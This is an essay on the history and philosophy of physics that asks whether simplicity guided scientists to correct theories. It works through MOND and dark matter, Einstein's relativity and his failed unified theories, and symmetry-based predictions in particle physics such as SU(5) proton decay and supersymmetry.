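MOND works very well for galaxies. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) argues against the theory but still credits it with "unparalleled predictive success" for the rotation of disc galaxies. *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* (2026) adds that it correctly describes how well dwarf galaxies in clusters resist disruption by tides. Dark matter can fit the rotation of galaxies too, but it doesn't directly explain why one formula containing only the ordinary matter should predict it so well. In *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum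 description length*, Desmond (2025) tried to improve that formula by automated search. Simulations of dark matter tend to produce haloes that are too dense at the centre, and nobody has directly detected a dark matter particle after decades of experiments.

On larger scales, dark matter does better than MOND. MOND reduces the unseen matter needed to explain clusters of galaxies but doesn't eliminate it. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other. Most of their ordinary matter was gas, which slowed in the collision, but the bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass kept going.

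The strongest evidence for dark matter comes from the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has travelled freely since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky because sound waves were passing through the hot early gas, and a graph of the variations against their angular size has a series of peaks. The pressure of light made ordinary matter rebound each time gravity compressed it. Dark matter was unaffected by this pressure and kept pulling inwards, which strengthened the first and third peaks relative to the second. General relativity with ordinary matter alone predicts a third peak much lower than the one observed.

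Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a relativistic version of MOND in 2021 that fits these peaks. According to *Experimental predictions of the $E_8 \times \omega E_8$ octonionic unification program* (2026), this version needs "substantial structure and careful tuning". Some physicists combine MOND with dark matter, which gives up the parsimony that made MOND attractive. *Is MOND an Emergent Effective Law of a Complex Dark Matter Sector?* (2026) concludes that unseen matter exists and that MOND's formula describes how it behaves in galaxies. *The relevance of the cosmic microwave background for cosmology* (2026) takes the opposite, minority view that observations have already refuted dark matter particles, because galaxies do not show the drag expected from moving through dark haloes.

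Pairs of stars in wide orbits around each other may settle part of the dispute. When two Sun-like stars are about 7,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, their accelerations are close to a₀. *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025) notes that dark matter makes up only about a hundred-thousandth of the mass within such an orbit, so adjusting a halo can't change the predicted orbital speed. Under MOND, the stars should orbit about 20% faster than under Newton's law, as if gravity were about 1.4 times as strong.

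Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict, but most favour Newtonian gravity. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) finds no sign of stronger gravity. It cites an analysis that attributes most of the earlier evidence for MOND to poor-quality samples, but also a rival team's study of 36 pairs of stars, which measured gravity at 1.6 ± 0.2 times its Newtonian strength. Because an unseen third star can make a pair appear to move too fast, much of the argument is about which pairs to exclude.

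### Could parsimony have picked the winners?

The review *Dark Matter* asks whether dark matter is another Neptune or another Vulcan, and Lahav and Massimi (2014) examine the same analogy in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*. We can't settle the question by parsimony, because parsimony couldn't have distinguished Neptune from Vulcan. Each hypothesis added one planet, a kind of object astronomers already accepted, to save the same law. The more parsimonious side lost the disputes over atoms and the neutrino, and it will have lost again if dark matter exists.

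Adding an unseen thing to keep a law unchanged is a form of simplicity, since it keeps the equations short. This worked for Neptune and the neutrino but failed for Vulcan and the ether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. Atoms don't fit the pattern, because accepting them meant weakening a law.

Physicists also had a reason unrelated to simplicity for keeping the old laws. A law applies to many things, so a change that removes one anomaly can easily create others, as Hall's exponent did for the Moon. By 1846 Newton's law had passed a great many tests, and by 1930 so had the conservation of energy. Those results were evidence for the laws, and would have counted just as much in favour of a complicated law.

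A law's past success counts for less in conditions where nobody has tested it. Newton's law first visibly failed at Mercury, the planet on which the Sun's gravity acts most strongly. Even Neptune accelerates towards the Sun at about 50,000 times a₀, the acceleration below which modified Newtonian dynamics departs from Newton's law, so the law's success with the planets is weak evidence that it holds in the outskirts of galaxies. Antoniou argues that physicists in the 1980s chose to work on dark matter because it promised to solve more problems, fitted better with established theories and could be tested independently. These were reasons to try dark matter first, and later measurements of the microwave background and the Bullet Cluster gave physicists stronger reasons to believe in it.

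An unseen thing can also make a theory too flexible, because its mass and position are adjustable parameters. Neptune was convincing because astronomers could check Le Verrier's calculated position with a telescope, whereas believers in Vulcan revised its orbit whenever it failed to appear. The Occam factor favours MOND over dark matter for the rotation of galaxies, because MOND uses the same constant for every galaxy while dark matter needs separate numbers for each halo. To explain the microwave background, however, MOND needs extra assumptions that dark matter does not.

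## Einstein's successes and his failed unified theory

General relativity explained Mercury's orbit without assuming an unseen planet, and Einstein later claimed that he had found the theory by looking for the simplest equations. He then spent some thirty years looking for a unified theory in the same way, and failed. His career also includes the clearest case in physics of two theories that made the same predictions but differed in simplicity.

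### Special relativity and Lorentz's ether

In the 1890s the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz developed a theory in which light is a wave in an ether that fills space and never moves. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so it should be moving through the ether, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect this motion. They sent light back and forth along two perpendicular paths of the same length L. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of one path, and c is the speed of light, the round trips should take

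$$t_{\text{along}} = \frac{2L/c}{1 - v^2/c^2}, \qquad t_{\text{across}} = \frac{2L/c}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

The trip along the direction of motion should have taken longer by about one part in 200 million. Michelson and Morley's apparatus could have detected a difference twenty times smaller, but they found none.

Lorentz concluded that a body moving through the ether shrinks in the direction of its motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two times equal. The Earth's diameter would shrink by about 6 centimetres, but no ruler could show this because the ruler would shrink too. He also found that electrical and optical experiments on a moving body give the same results as if the body were at rest, when described using a "local time" that varies from place to place. He regarded local time as a mathematical device, distinct from the true time of the ether. By 1905, after some corrections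 by Henri Poincaré, the theory implied that no electrical or optical experiment could reveal motion through the ether.

Einstein reached the same formulas as Lorentz in 1905 from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light in empty space. *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* (van Dongen, 2020) describes the result as essentially a reformulation of Lorentz's theory, with a new interpretation of time at its centre. Einstein pointed out that saying a train arrives at 7 o'clock means that its arrival and the hand of a clock pointing to 7 are simultaneous. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and in Einstein's theory none of them has the true time, so he dropped the ether as well. He also needed no separate assumption that moving objects shrink, because this followed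 from the postulates.

Experiments couldn't distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's. When Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons in 1906, he treated the two as a single "Lorentz–Einstein" theory and thought he had refuted it, but later experiments supported its formulas.

Even the Occam factor doesn't favour Einstein's theory over Lorentz's. Lorentz's theory has an extra parameter, the Earth's speed through the ether, but the data are equally probable whatever that speed is. Averaging over all possible speeds therefore changes nothing, and the Bayes factor is exactly 1. Anyone who preferred Einstein's theory on the evidence of 1905 had to do so for its simplicity, which makes this the clearest example of such a choice. But it is weak evidence that simplicity leads to the truth, because no measurement could have favoured Lorentz's theory over Einstein's. The choice may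 only reflect physicists' taste, and Lorentz himself never gave up the ether.

One reply is that relativity won because of how physicists later used it. Lorentz had to assume that the forces holding bodies together change with motion just as electrical forces do. Einstein's postulates cover every force, including those nobody had yet discovered. Muons, unstable relatives of the electron, decay through the weak nuclear force, which was unknown in 1905. At rest they last 2.2 microseconds on average. In a 1970s experiment at CERN, muons travelling at 99.94% of the speed of light lasted about 64 microseconds, as relativity predicts.

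A follower of Lorentz could add the assumption that the weak force obeys the same rule, much as a follower of Ptolemy could have required one circle in every planet's model to follow the Sun. Einstein's theory needed no such addition, so the later evidence does support relativity. But it supports the unification of all forces under one rule, and doesn't show that there is no ether.

### Nordström's simpler theory of gravity

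Special relativity conflicted with Newton's law of gravity, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. Newton's theory can be written with a single function, the gravitational potential, which has one value at each point in space. The simplest repair is to add a term to the equation for this potential so that changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. According to Norton (2005), in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, Einstein tried this by 1907 but gave it up because he was convinced that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. In the repaired theory, a body moving sideways at speed v falls with an acceleration that is smaller by the factor 1 − v²/c², so a hot gas would fall more slowly than a cold one because its molecules move faster.

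Norton considers this rejection too hasty. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a version that avoided the problem, with so much help from Einstein that Norton suggests naming it after both of them. Einstein briefly thought he had found another fatal objection. According to the theory, light in a mirrored box would weigh three times as much as the same light between movable mirrors in a fixed shaft. Someone could lower the light in the box, raise it again in the shaft for a third of the work, and get energy from nothing. That summer he and Nordström found that the energy balances if bodies change size as they move through a gravitational field.

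Einstein's 1913 theory, written with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, had ten functions in place of Nordström's one. Together they make up the *metric*, which converts differences in coordinates into measured distances and times. *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (Weinstein 2012) describes a letter of January 1914 in which Einstein conceded that Nordström's theory was more natural but expressed confidence in his own. One of his main reasons was an idea he credited to Ernst Mach, that a body's inertia comes from its interaction with all the other matter in the universe. Nordström's theory didn't satisfy this idea. But general relativity in its final form doesn't either, as *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton 2020) points out, and Einstein eventually abandoned the idea.

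| Theory | Functions | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordström, 1913 | 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 10 | 0.83 | 18 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 10 | 1.75 | 43 |
| Observed | | 1.75 | 43 |

The figure of −7, a shift in the wrong direction, follows from the analysis in *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010). Neither of the 1913 theories could explain Mercury's orbit, and nobody had yet measured the bending of starlight. Einstein pressed astronomers to measure it during the 1914 eclipse, but they obtained no measurement. A successful measurement would have counted against both theories, since the true value is about twice what he then predicted.

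British astronomers measured the bending of starlight by the Sun at an eclipse in 1919, and the result ruled out Nordström's theory. *Progress and Gravity* (2019) uses Bayes' theorem to compare the two theories and finds that before the eclipse only Mercury's motion gave a rational reason to prefer general relativity, "and not necessarily even then". A physicist with a strong prior for simplicity might have kept Nordström's theory and attributed Mercury's motion to unseen matter near the Sun.

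Simplicity, measured by the number of functions, clearly failed as a guide here. The theories of 1913 were real rivals, the evidence at the time couldn't decide between them, and a later measurement went against the simpler one.

### How general relativity is simple

General relativity is simple in a different way, because its principles leave little choice of equations. Its central idea is that matter curves space and time, so its equations must connect curvature to T_μν, the density and flow of energy and momentum. Suppose that the side describing curvature contains only the metric and its first and second derivatives, with the second derivatives appearing in the simplest (linear) way. Two ingredients are then available, the Ricci tensor R_μν and the metric g_μν multiplied by the curvature scalar R:

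$$a\,R_{\mu\nu} + b\,g_{\mu\nu}R = k\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

Conservation of energy and momentum requires the divergence of the right-hand side to be zero. It is a mathematical fact that the divergence of R_μν is half the gradient of R, while that of g_μν R is the whole gradient. The left-hand side therefore has zero divergence in general only if a/2 + b = 0. With a set to 1, this gives

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{\mu\nu}R = k\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

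Einstein's equation must agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak, which fixes the constant k. Apart from an optional term, the cosmological constant, nothing else in the equation can be adjusted. Asaph Hall could slightly change the exponent in Newton's law, but changing the ½ in Einstein's equation would violate the conservation law.

Nordström's theory is also compact in this language. In 1914 Einstein and the physicist Adriaan Fokker showed that its equation is R = kT, where T is a single number derived from T_μν. But the theory also assumes that in some coordinates the speed of light is constant everywhere. General relativity drops this assumption and therefore needs nine more functions, so which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts functions or assumptions.

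The argument that general relativity is nearly unique also assumes some simplicity at the start. Einstein emphasised *general covariance*, the requirement that the equations keep the same form in all coordinates. In 1917 the physicist Erich Kretschmann objected that almost any theory can meet this requirement if written cleverly enough, and Norton agrees. Much of the restriction on possible theories comes from excluding other fields and higher derivatives, and many other theories of gravity are possible if those are allowed.

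### How Einstein found the equations

In 1912 Einstein distrusted mathematical beauty. He complained to his friend Michele Besso that Max Abraham's rival theory of gravity came from "nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty", and admitted that its formulas had fooled him too for two weeks. By 10 June 1933, when he gave the Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford, he had changed his mind. He said that experience justified the belief that "nature is the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (Norton, 2000) argues that Einstein learned this lesson mainly from his struggle with general relativity.

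Einstein and Grossmann had approached the problem from two directions. Sometimes they started from physical requirements, such as the conservation of energy and agreement with Newton's law for weak gravity, and checked whether the resulting equations were generally covariant. At other times they started from the mathematics of curved spaces and checked whether the equations met the physical requirements. Einstein's notebook shows that he considered nearly correct equations in 1912 and 1913. He rejected them largely because he wrongly thought they conflicted with Newton's law. The theory he published instead met the physical requirements but was not generally covariant.

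In the autumn of 1915 Einstein found that this theory failed for rotating coordinates. He returned to the equations he had rejected, and by 25 November he had the final ones, narrowly ahead of the mathematician David Hilbert. In Norton's account, Einstein concluded that neglecting the mathematics had delayed him by about three years and nearly lost him the credit for the discovery.

In *Arch and scaffold*, Janssen and Renn (2015) call Einstein's later recollections "highly misleading". They think he reached the new equations by modifying the old theory, whose structure he had copied from electromagnetism. The old theory defined the gravitational field by a single term, a gradient of the metric. Replacing this with a sum of three such terms and keeping the rest of the structure gives the equations of his first November paper. Einstein told a colleague that this change was the key to the solution.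 A book reviewed in Mathematical Reviews (2023) also argues that the analogy with electromagnetism guided him more than elegance did.

Janssen and Renn acknowledge that the surviving documents don't show which step came first. In his 2020 reply, Norton sees no reason to doubt that covariance impressed Einstein as much as Einstein said at the time, but he agrees that energy conservation and Newton's law limited Einstein's choices throughout.

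The events of that November also suggest that he needed both. On 11 November Einstein proposed R_μν = kT_μν (up to a sign), which is simpler than the final equation. It conflicts with energy conservation unless the trace T is zero, so he briefly supposed that all matter was electromagnetic in origin. Two weeks later he added a term equivalent to the one with the ½, and energy conservation gave him a strong reason to add it. The two versions agree in empty space, which is why his calculation for Mercury, dated 18 November, survived the change. If he had just chosen the simplest covariant equation, he would have kept the 11 November version, which was wrong.

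Einstein's account of the discovery became more one-sided over the years. Van Dongen quotes a 1918 letter in which Einstein wrote that he had learned from the search to build theories on "generalizable facts". In his 1949 autobiography, he wrote that no collection of facts could lead to such equations, and in 1954 he claimed that only a purely formal principle could have done so. By then he was defending his unified field theory, and van Dongen argues that he adjusted the story, perhaps unconsciously, to justify it. Einstein also claimed that Max Planck's early work on the quantum owed nothing to surprising experiments, which is false. But he had already praised the mathematical method in his paper of 4 November 1915, so he didn't invent the whole story in old age.

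### Three decades of unified theories

Einstein wanted a single field to account for both gravity and electromagnetism, with electrons and protons appearing as solutions of its equations. General relativity uses all ten functions of the metric for gravity, so he looked for a richer geometry. One option was to add a fifth dimension, which gives the metric 15 functions, of which ten describe gravity, four describe electromagnetism and one is left over. Another was to describe space and time as twisted instead of curved, which takes 16 functions. Each geometry has its own simplest equations, and simplicity alone gave him little help in choosing a geometry.

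Einstein repeatedly praised new equations for their logical simplicity and then abandoned them when they didn't produce the particles he wanted. In the 1933 lecture, for example, he called *semivectors* the simplest fields after ordinary vectors and said that they described essential properties of electrical particles in a natural way. Van Dongen reports that the result was spurious and that Einstein soon dropped the idea.

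Einstein had once been quick to reject an elegant theory that contradicted the facts. In 1918 the mathematician Hermann Weyl unified gravity and electromagnetism with a geometry in which the rate of a clock depends on where it has been. Einstein called the paper a stroke of genius but objected that atoms behave like clocks. If Weyl were right, atoms of the same element with different histories would emit different frequencies of light, and elements wouldn't have the sharp spectral lines that physicists observe.

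Einstein's later theories were often too difficult to test in this way. In a letter of August 1954, quoted in *Einstein's Triumph Over the Spacetime* (2002), he wrote that while mathematical difficulties hide a theory's physical content, logical simplicity is the only criterion of its value, though an insufficient one.

### Why the method worked only once

All bodies fall with the same acceleration, which suggested to Einstein that their paths under gravity could reflect the shape of space and time. He had no similar clue for electromagnetism, since an electron and a proton in the same electric field accelerate in opposite directions, and the electron's acceleration is about 1,800 times as large. He could also test general relativity against the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, but he had no comparable anomaly to test a unified theory. Meanwhile,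 physicists studying atomic nuclei were finding evidence of two more forces, which his theories left out.

Norton argues more generally that a search for simple equations can succeed only in a suitable mathematical language. Someone who wrote down the simplest equations of classical mechanics would be unlikely to arrive at quantum mechanics. Physicists developed that theory with constant help from experiments, and Einstein called an early version "a true witches' multiplication table". Mathematicians later found a language in which it looks natural. Norton suspects that many successful theories look simple because people have worked hard to make them so. He adds that one success isn't enough to tell a good method from a lucky one, and that the unified theory would have had to be the second success.

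Einstein's failure doesn't prove that the basic laws are complicated, since a simple unified theory may exist that he had no way to find. Some physicists now looking for one see him as a forerunner, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Einstein's Unification*. But his failure does count against his claim to David Bohm that a search guided by simplicity needs few facts. In 1915 his faith in simplicity helped him choose among a few equations that he could check against Newton's law, the conservation of energy and the orbit of Mercury. He had far fewer such checks for his unified theories, and thirty years of looking for simple equations produced none that physicists still use as a theory of nature.

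## Symmetry and unification in particle physics

Einstein's unified theories left out the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force, which causes beta decay. After the Second World War, physicists made rapid progress on both, often by guessing a symmetry and working out which particles and processes it required. Several of these guesses were right, but others that seemed just as convincing at the time were wrong.

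### The particle that completed a pattern

By the early 1960s, accelerators had produced dozens of short-lived particles that respond to the strong force. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently proposed that these particles obey a symmetry, SU(3), which sorts them into families of certain sizes, such as 8, 10 or 27.

The physics blog Backreaction (2006) describes how this led to a prediction. In July 1962 physicists knew of nine similar particles that might belong together. Four had a mass of about 1,232 MeV (the proton's is 938), three about 1,385 and two about 1,530. Rows of four, three and two suggest a triangle with one particle missing at the tip. Since the mass rises by about 150 MeV per row, the tenth particle should have a mass of about 1,680 MeV. It should also have negative charge and a *strangeness* of −3 (strangeness is a number that the strong force conserves).

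The nine particles would also have fitted into a family of 27. But that family includes particles that should appear when positive kaons strike neutrons, and Sulamith and Gerson Goldhaber had looked for these and found none. Ne'eman learned this from the Goldhabers on the way to the conference where the new particles were discussed. Gell-Mann had heard it too, and he spoke first, predicting an "omega-minus" at 1,685 MeV. So physicists had experimental grounds for choosing the smaller family and didn't have to choose it for its simplicity.

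A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory found the particle in early 1964 after scanning, as Gell-Mann recalled, two million feet of film. Physics Today's *Omega minus theory and fact* gives its mass as 1,686 ± 12 MeV and its strangeness as −3. Physicists confirmed its predicted spin only in 2006.

The search could easily have failed, so this was a success for symmetry. But SU(3) turned out not to be a basic law. The particles consist of quarks, and the pattern appears because three of the six kinds of quark are fairly light. The mass rises from row to row because each row contains one more strange quark, which is heavier than the other two light kinds, up to the omega-minus, which consists of three strange quarks.

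### Joining the weak force to electromagnetism

In the 1960s Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed a theory that treats electromagnetism and the weak force together. Its symmetry requires four force-carrying particles: the photon, the charged W⁺ and W⁻, and a neutral particle, the Z. The symmetry alone would make all four massless. The theory adds the Higgs field, which gives mass to the W and Z but not to the photon. The weak force has a short range because the W and Z are massive.

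Nobody had seen any effect of the Z. If it existed, a neutrino could bounce off another particle and remain a neutrino, a process that physicists call a *neutral current*. Experimenters at CERN observed such collisions in 1973. The rate of these collisions determines an adjustable parameter of the theory, the mixing angle θ_W, which in turn gives the masses of the new particles:

$$M_W \approx \frac{37.3\ \text{GeV}}{\sin\theta_W}, \qquad M_Z = \frac{M_W}{\cos\theta_W}$$

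Measurements gave a value of about 0.23 for sin²θ_W, from which the theory predicted a mass of about 78 GeV for the W and 89 GeV for the Z (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). Quantum corrections raise both by about 3%. CERN produced both particles in 1983, and their masses, now known to be 80.4 and 91.2 GeV, agreed with the theory. Physicists did not find the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the Higgs field, until 2012, partly because the theory did not predict its mass.

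This is strong evidence for unification, but the theory is only partly unified, since it has two independent force strengths. In 1972 Howard Georgi and Glashow proposed a more unified rival with one force strength and no Z, although it needed some extra heavy relatives of the electron. The discovery of neutral currents ruled it out.

### Mirror symmetry

Until 1957 nearly all physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right. If so, the mirror image of any process should be equally common in the same circumstances. This symmetry, *parity*, held in every test involving gravity, electromagnetism or the strong force.

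Two unstable particles, the theta and the tau, first gave physicists reason to doubt that parity always held. They had the same mass and lifetime, but the theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three. If parity held, a single particle couldn't do both. Physicists could therefore either accept two strangely similar particles or give up the symmetry and treat them as one. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested parity in weak decays, and they suggested experiments to do so.

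Chien-Shiung Wu carried out one of these experiments with a group at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. She used cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope whose nuclei spin and act like tiny magnets. At ordinary temperatures the nuclei point in random directions. The group cooled them to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up their spins. A detector above the sample counted the electrons emitted upwards. The group then reversed the field, which flipped the spins, and counted again.

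The counts differed because the electrons came out mainly opposite to the spin. As the sample warmed over several minutes, the nuclei lost their alignment and the difference disappeared, which showed that the alignment had caused it.

This violates parity, as an upright mirror beside the apparatus would show. In the mirror, a nucleus spinning clockwise appears to spin anticlockwise, but an electron moving downwards still moves downwards. Electrons that come out mainly opposite to the spin therefore appear in the mirror to come out mainly along it. Cobalt nuclei in nature don't emit electrons that way.

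Richard Feynman had offered odds of 50 to 1 that parity would hold, which amounts to a prior of about 98%. When it did not, physicists hoped that nature would at least be symmetric if one reflected a process in a mirror and also swapped particles with antiparticles. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch found that kaon decays slightly violate this symmetry too.

The basic laws remained simple even without parity. The charged carriers of the weak force, the W particles, act only on "left-handed" particles. A fast-moving particle is left-handed if it spins like a left-handed screw. The theta and tau turned out to be one particle, the charged kaon. Physicists therefore lost the symmetry they had trusted most, but they ended up with fewer particles and a still concise law.

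### SU(5) and the decay of the proton

By the mid-1970s the electroweak theory and a theory of the strong force made up the *Standard Model*, which has three force strengths. The lightest family of matter particles has 15 states, counting left- and right-handed states and the three varieties of each quark separately, and the Standard Model sorts them into five groups. In 1974 Georgi and Glashow found a larger symmetry, SU(5), that gives all three forces a single strength at very high energy and sorts the 15 states into only two groups, one of five and one of ten.

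SU(5) explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's, a fact that experiments had shown with great precision but that the Standard Model had simply accommodated. The group of five contains three varieties of the anti-down quark, the electron and the neutrino, and SU(5) requires their electric charges to add up to zero. The neutrino has no charge and the electron has −1, so each anti-down quark must have +1/3, and the proton's charge then comes out at exactly +1. "We thought it was absolutely beautiful," Glashow recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Grand Unification Dream Kept at Bay* (2016).

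SU(5) has 24 force carriers, 12 more than the Standard Model. The new ones can turn a quark into an electron-like particle, so protons should occasionally decay, usually into a positron and a pion. The average lifetime is roughly

$$\tau \approx \frac{M^4}{\alpha^2\, m_p^5}$$

where M is the mass of the new carriers, α is the strength of the unified force and m_p is the proton's mass (in units that physicists choose to make the formula short). Making the carriers ten times heavier makes the proton last 10,000 times as long.

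Physics Today's *Proton decay not seen at predicted rate*, from September 1983, gives a widely accepted prediction of 4.5 × 10²⁹ years for this kind of decay, uncertain by a factor of 50 either way. Experiments can test such a long lifetime by watching a very large number of protons. The Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven (IMB) detector, in a salt mine near Cleveland, monitored 3,300 tonnes of water, which contain about 10³³ protons, for the flashes of light that the predicted decays would have produced. It recorded no such decays in 130 days, when it should have recorded almost a thousand if the central prediction was right, and at least eleven if the lifetime was at the upper end of the predicted range.

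| Year | Detector | Minimum lifetime for decay into a positron and a pion (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | IMB | 1.0 × 10³² |
| 1998 | Super-Kamiokande | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 2016 | Super-Kamiokande | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |
| 2020 | Super-Kamiokande | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

These limits hold at 90% confidence. The 1998 figure comes from Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues' *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*. By then, *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* had given 10³² years as a conservative upper bound on the minimal theory's prediction. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues set the strongest limit so far in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020). Searches for rarer kinds of decay have also found nothing, including two from 2026: Abe, Abe and colleagues' *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton and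 a massless*.

SU(5) failed in other ways too. It had predicted the mixing angle θ_W, which the electroweak theory does not predict, and in 1983 Physics Today called this prediction "astonishingly accurate". More precise measurements later contradicted it, which *Supersymmetry and Grand Unification* considers enough to exclude the minimal theory. SU(5) also implied the wrong masses for some quarks.

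This was a fair test of unification because the Standard Model, its rival, also fitted the data available in 1974. A later measurement contradicted the more unified theory.

Physicists can still rescue SU(5) by complicating it. Physics Today noted in 1983 that extra particles would make the theory agree with almost any proton lifetime, but that it would then lose its clean prediction of the mixing angle. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (Senjanović and Zantedeschi, 2024) keeps the original particles and adds further terms to the equations. The mass M is then at most 2 × 10¹⁴ GeV, for which the formula above gives a proton lifetime of less than 10²⁹ years. But the new terms also let the mixing between types of quark and electron-like particle vary, and for suitable values the proton lasts about 100,000 times as long. The Occam factor penalises the flexibility of these theories, and a failure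 to find proton decay will rarely refute them all.

Theories with a larger symmetry than SU(5) can also allow longer proton lifetimes. According to *Baryon Number Violation* (2025), the Hyper-Kamiokande detector should start operating in 2027 and be sensitive to lifetimes of up to 10³⁵ years. Quanta Magazine reports that one surviving theory, "flipped SU(5)", predicts a lifetime between 10³⁴ and 10³⁶ years, so even this detector may be unable to confirm it or rule it out.

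### Neutrinos with mass

Super-Kamiokande didn't find proton decay, but in 1998 it refuted another simple assumption, that neutrinos have no mass. Experiments had detected only left-handed neutrinos, so the simplest version of the Standard Model leaves out right-handed ones. In the model, a particle normally needs both left-handed and right-handed states to have mass, so this version makes neutrinos massless. No measurement required them to have mass when the model was formulated.

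Neutrinos come in three types, and if they have different masses, one type can turn into another as it travels. This is *neutrino oscillation*. When two types are involved, the probability of a change is

$$P = \sin^2(2\theta)\,\sin^2\!\left(1.27\,\Delta m^2\,\frac{L}{E}\right)$$

where θ measures how strongly the types mix, Δm² is the difference between the squares of the masses (in electronvolts squared), L is the distance in kilometres and E is the energy in GeV. If all neutrinos are massless, Δm² is zero and no neutrino ever changes type.

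Cosmic rays produce muon neutrinos all over the Earth's atmosphere. Those from directly above the detector have travelled about 15 kilometres, and those from directly below about 12,800. At high energies, massless neutrinos should arrive in equal numbers from both directions. Super-Kamiokande found about half as many muon neutrinos from below as from above. With the modern value of Δm², the difference between the squared neutrino masses, of about 0.0025 eV², a neutrino of 1 GeV has almost no chance of changing type in 15 kilometres. Over 12,800 kilometres it oscillates many times and, with strong mixing, has about an even chance of having changed type.

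Some theories with a larger symmetry than SU(5) had always included right-handed neutrinos. The discovery therefore counted against the version with the fewest particles and parameters, but not against symmetry or unification.

### Why physicists expected supersymmetry

Naturalness, the expectation that a theory's numbers won't have to cancel each other with great precision, once led to a clear success. In a theory with only three quarks, certain rare decays of kaons should have been far more common than they were. In 1970 Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani showed that a fourth quark, charm, would suppress these decays automatically, and experimenters found it in 1974. According to CERN Courier, however, Glashow and James Bjorken had already proposed charm in 1964 for another reason, to match the four known leptons (the electron, the muon and their neutrinos) with four quarks.

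The Higgs boson poses a similar problem on a much larger scale. Quantum effects should add huge amounts to its mass, and therefore to the masses of the W and Z. *It's all in your head* illustrates this with a simplified formula for the mass of the Z:

$$M_Z^2 = \Lambda^2 - \mu^2$$

Here μ is an adjustable parameter, and Λ is the energy at which new physics takes over. That energy is perhaps 10¹⁸ GeV, where gravity becomes important for particles. M_Z is about 100 GeV, so μ² has to cancel all but one part in 10³² of Λ².

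*Supersymmetry* avoids this coincidence by giving every known particle a partner with a different spin, whose quantum effects have the opposite sign. If the partners had the same masses as the known particles, the effects would cancel completely. Experiments would have found such light partners long ago, so any partners must be heavier, which leaves some of the effects uncancelled. This remainder grows with the partners' mass. For it to stay small, the partners should not be much heavier than the Higgs boson, which put them within reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Supersymmetry also makes the strengths of the three forces meet almost exactly at high energy, which they don't do in the Standard Model.

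Supersymmetry proposes an elegant symmetry, but it also makes particle physics more complicated. It roughly doubles the number of particles, and its minimal version adds more than 100 adjustable parameters, most of which describe the new particles' masses and mixing.

The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found no supersymmetric particles. Searches in its data from 2015 to 2018 excluded partners of the gluon, which carries the strong force, up to about 2,300 GeV, and partners of the top quark up to about 1,300 GeV. These limits depend on simple assumptions about how the partners decay, and lighter partners could escape detection if they decay in other ways. *Bayesian analysis and naturalness of (Next-to-)Minimal Supersymmetric Models* (2017) found that the Z boson's mass alone favours partners about as heavy as the Z, but that including the measured Higgs mass raises the favoured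 masses to several thousand GeV.

### Did beauty lead physicists astray?

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks that this failure was avoidable. Her book *Lost in Math* argues that a taste for beauty misled her field, and *Screams for Explanation* (Hossenfelder 2018) applies this criticism to naturalness. She says that we need a probability distribution for a number before we can call it improbable, and we have only one set of laws from which to estimate that distribution. Physicists usually assume that numbers near 1 are typical. If they assumed instead that numbers near 10⁻¹⁴ are typical, 10⁻¹⁴ would be natural.

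She also finds the historical record of naturalness weak. The charm quark is the only case she knows of in which naturalness led to a prediction, because physicists recognised the other supposed successes only afterwards. Her best example of a failure is the objection, which Tycho shared, that Copernicus left too large a gap between Saturn and the stars. Those who raised it assumed, without evidence, that distances in the heavens should be of similar size. Such mistakes can be expensive, and she says that naturalness and related ideas helped to motivate experiments that cost billions of dollars.

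*It's all in your head* replies that the probabilities describe our ignorance, not a lottery among universes. If we don't know even the rough size of μ, the data favour an alternative theory, in which the Z's mass equals μ, over the formula above by about 10³² to 1. This is an Occam factor, because the formula mostly predicts a far heavier Z. Changing the prior for μ hardly helps the formula unless the new prior has an extraordinarily narrow peak at exactly the right value. The essay accepts Hossenfelder's point that someone could have equally strong prior reasons to reject the alternative theory.

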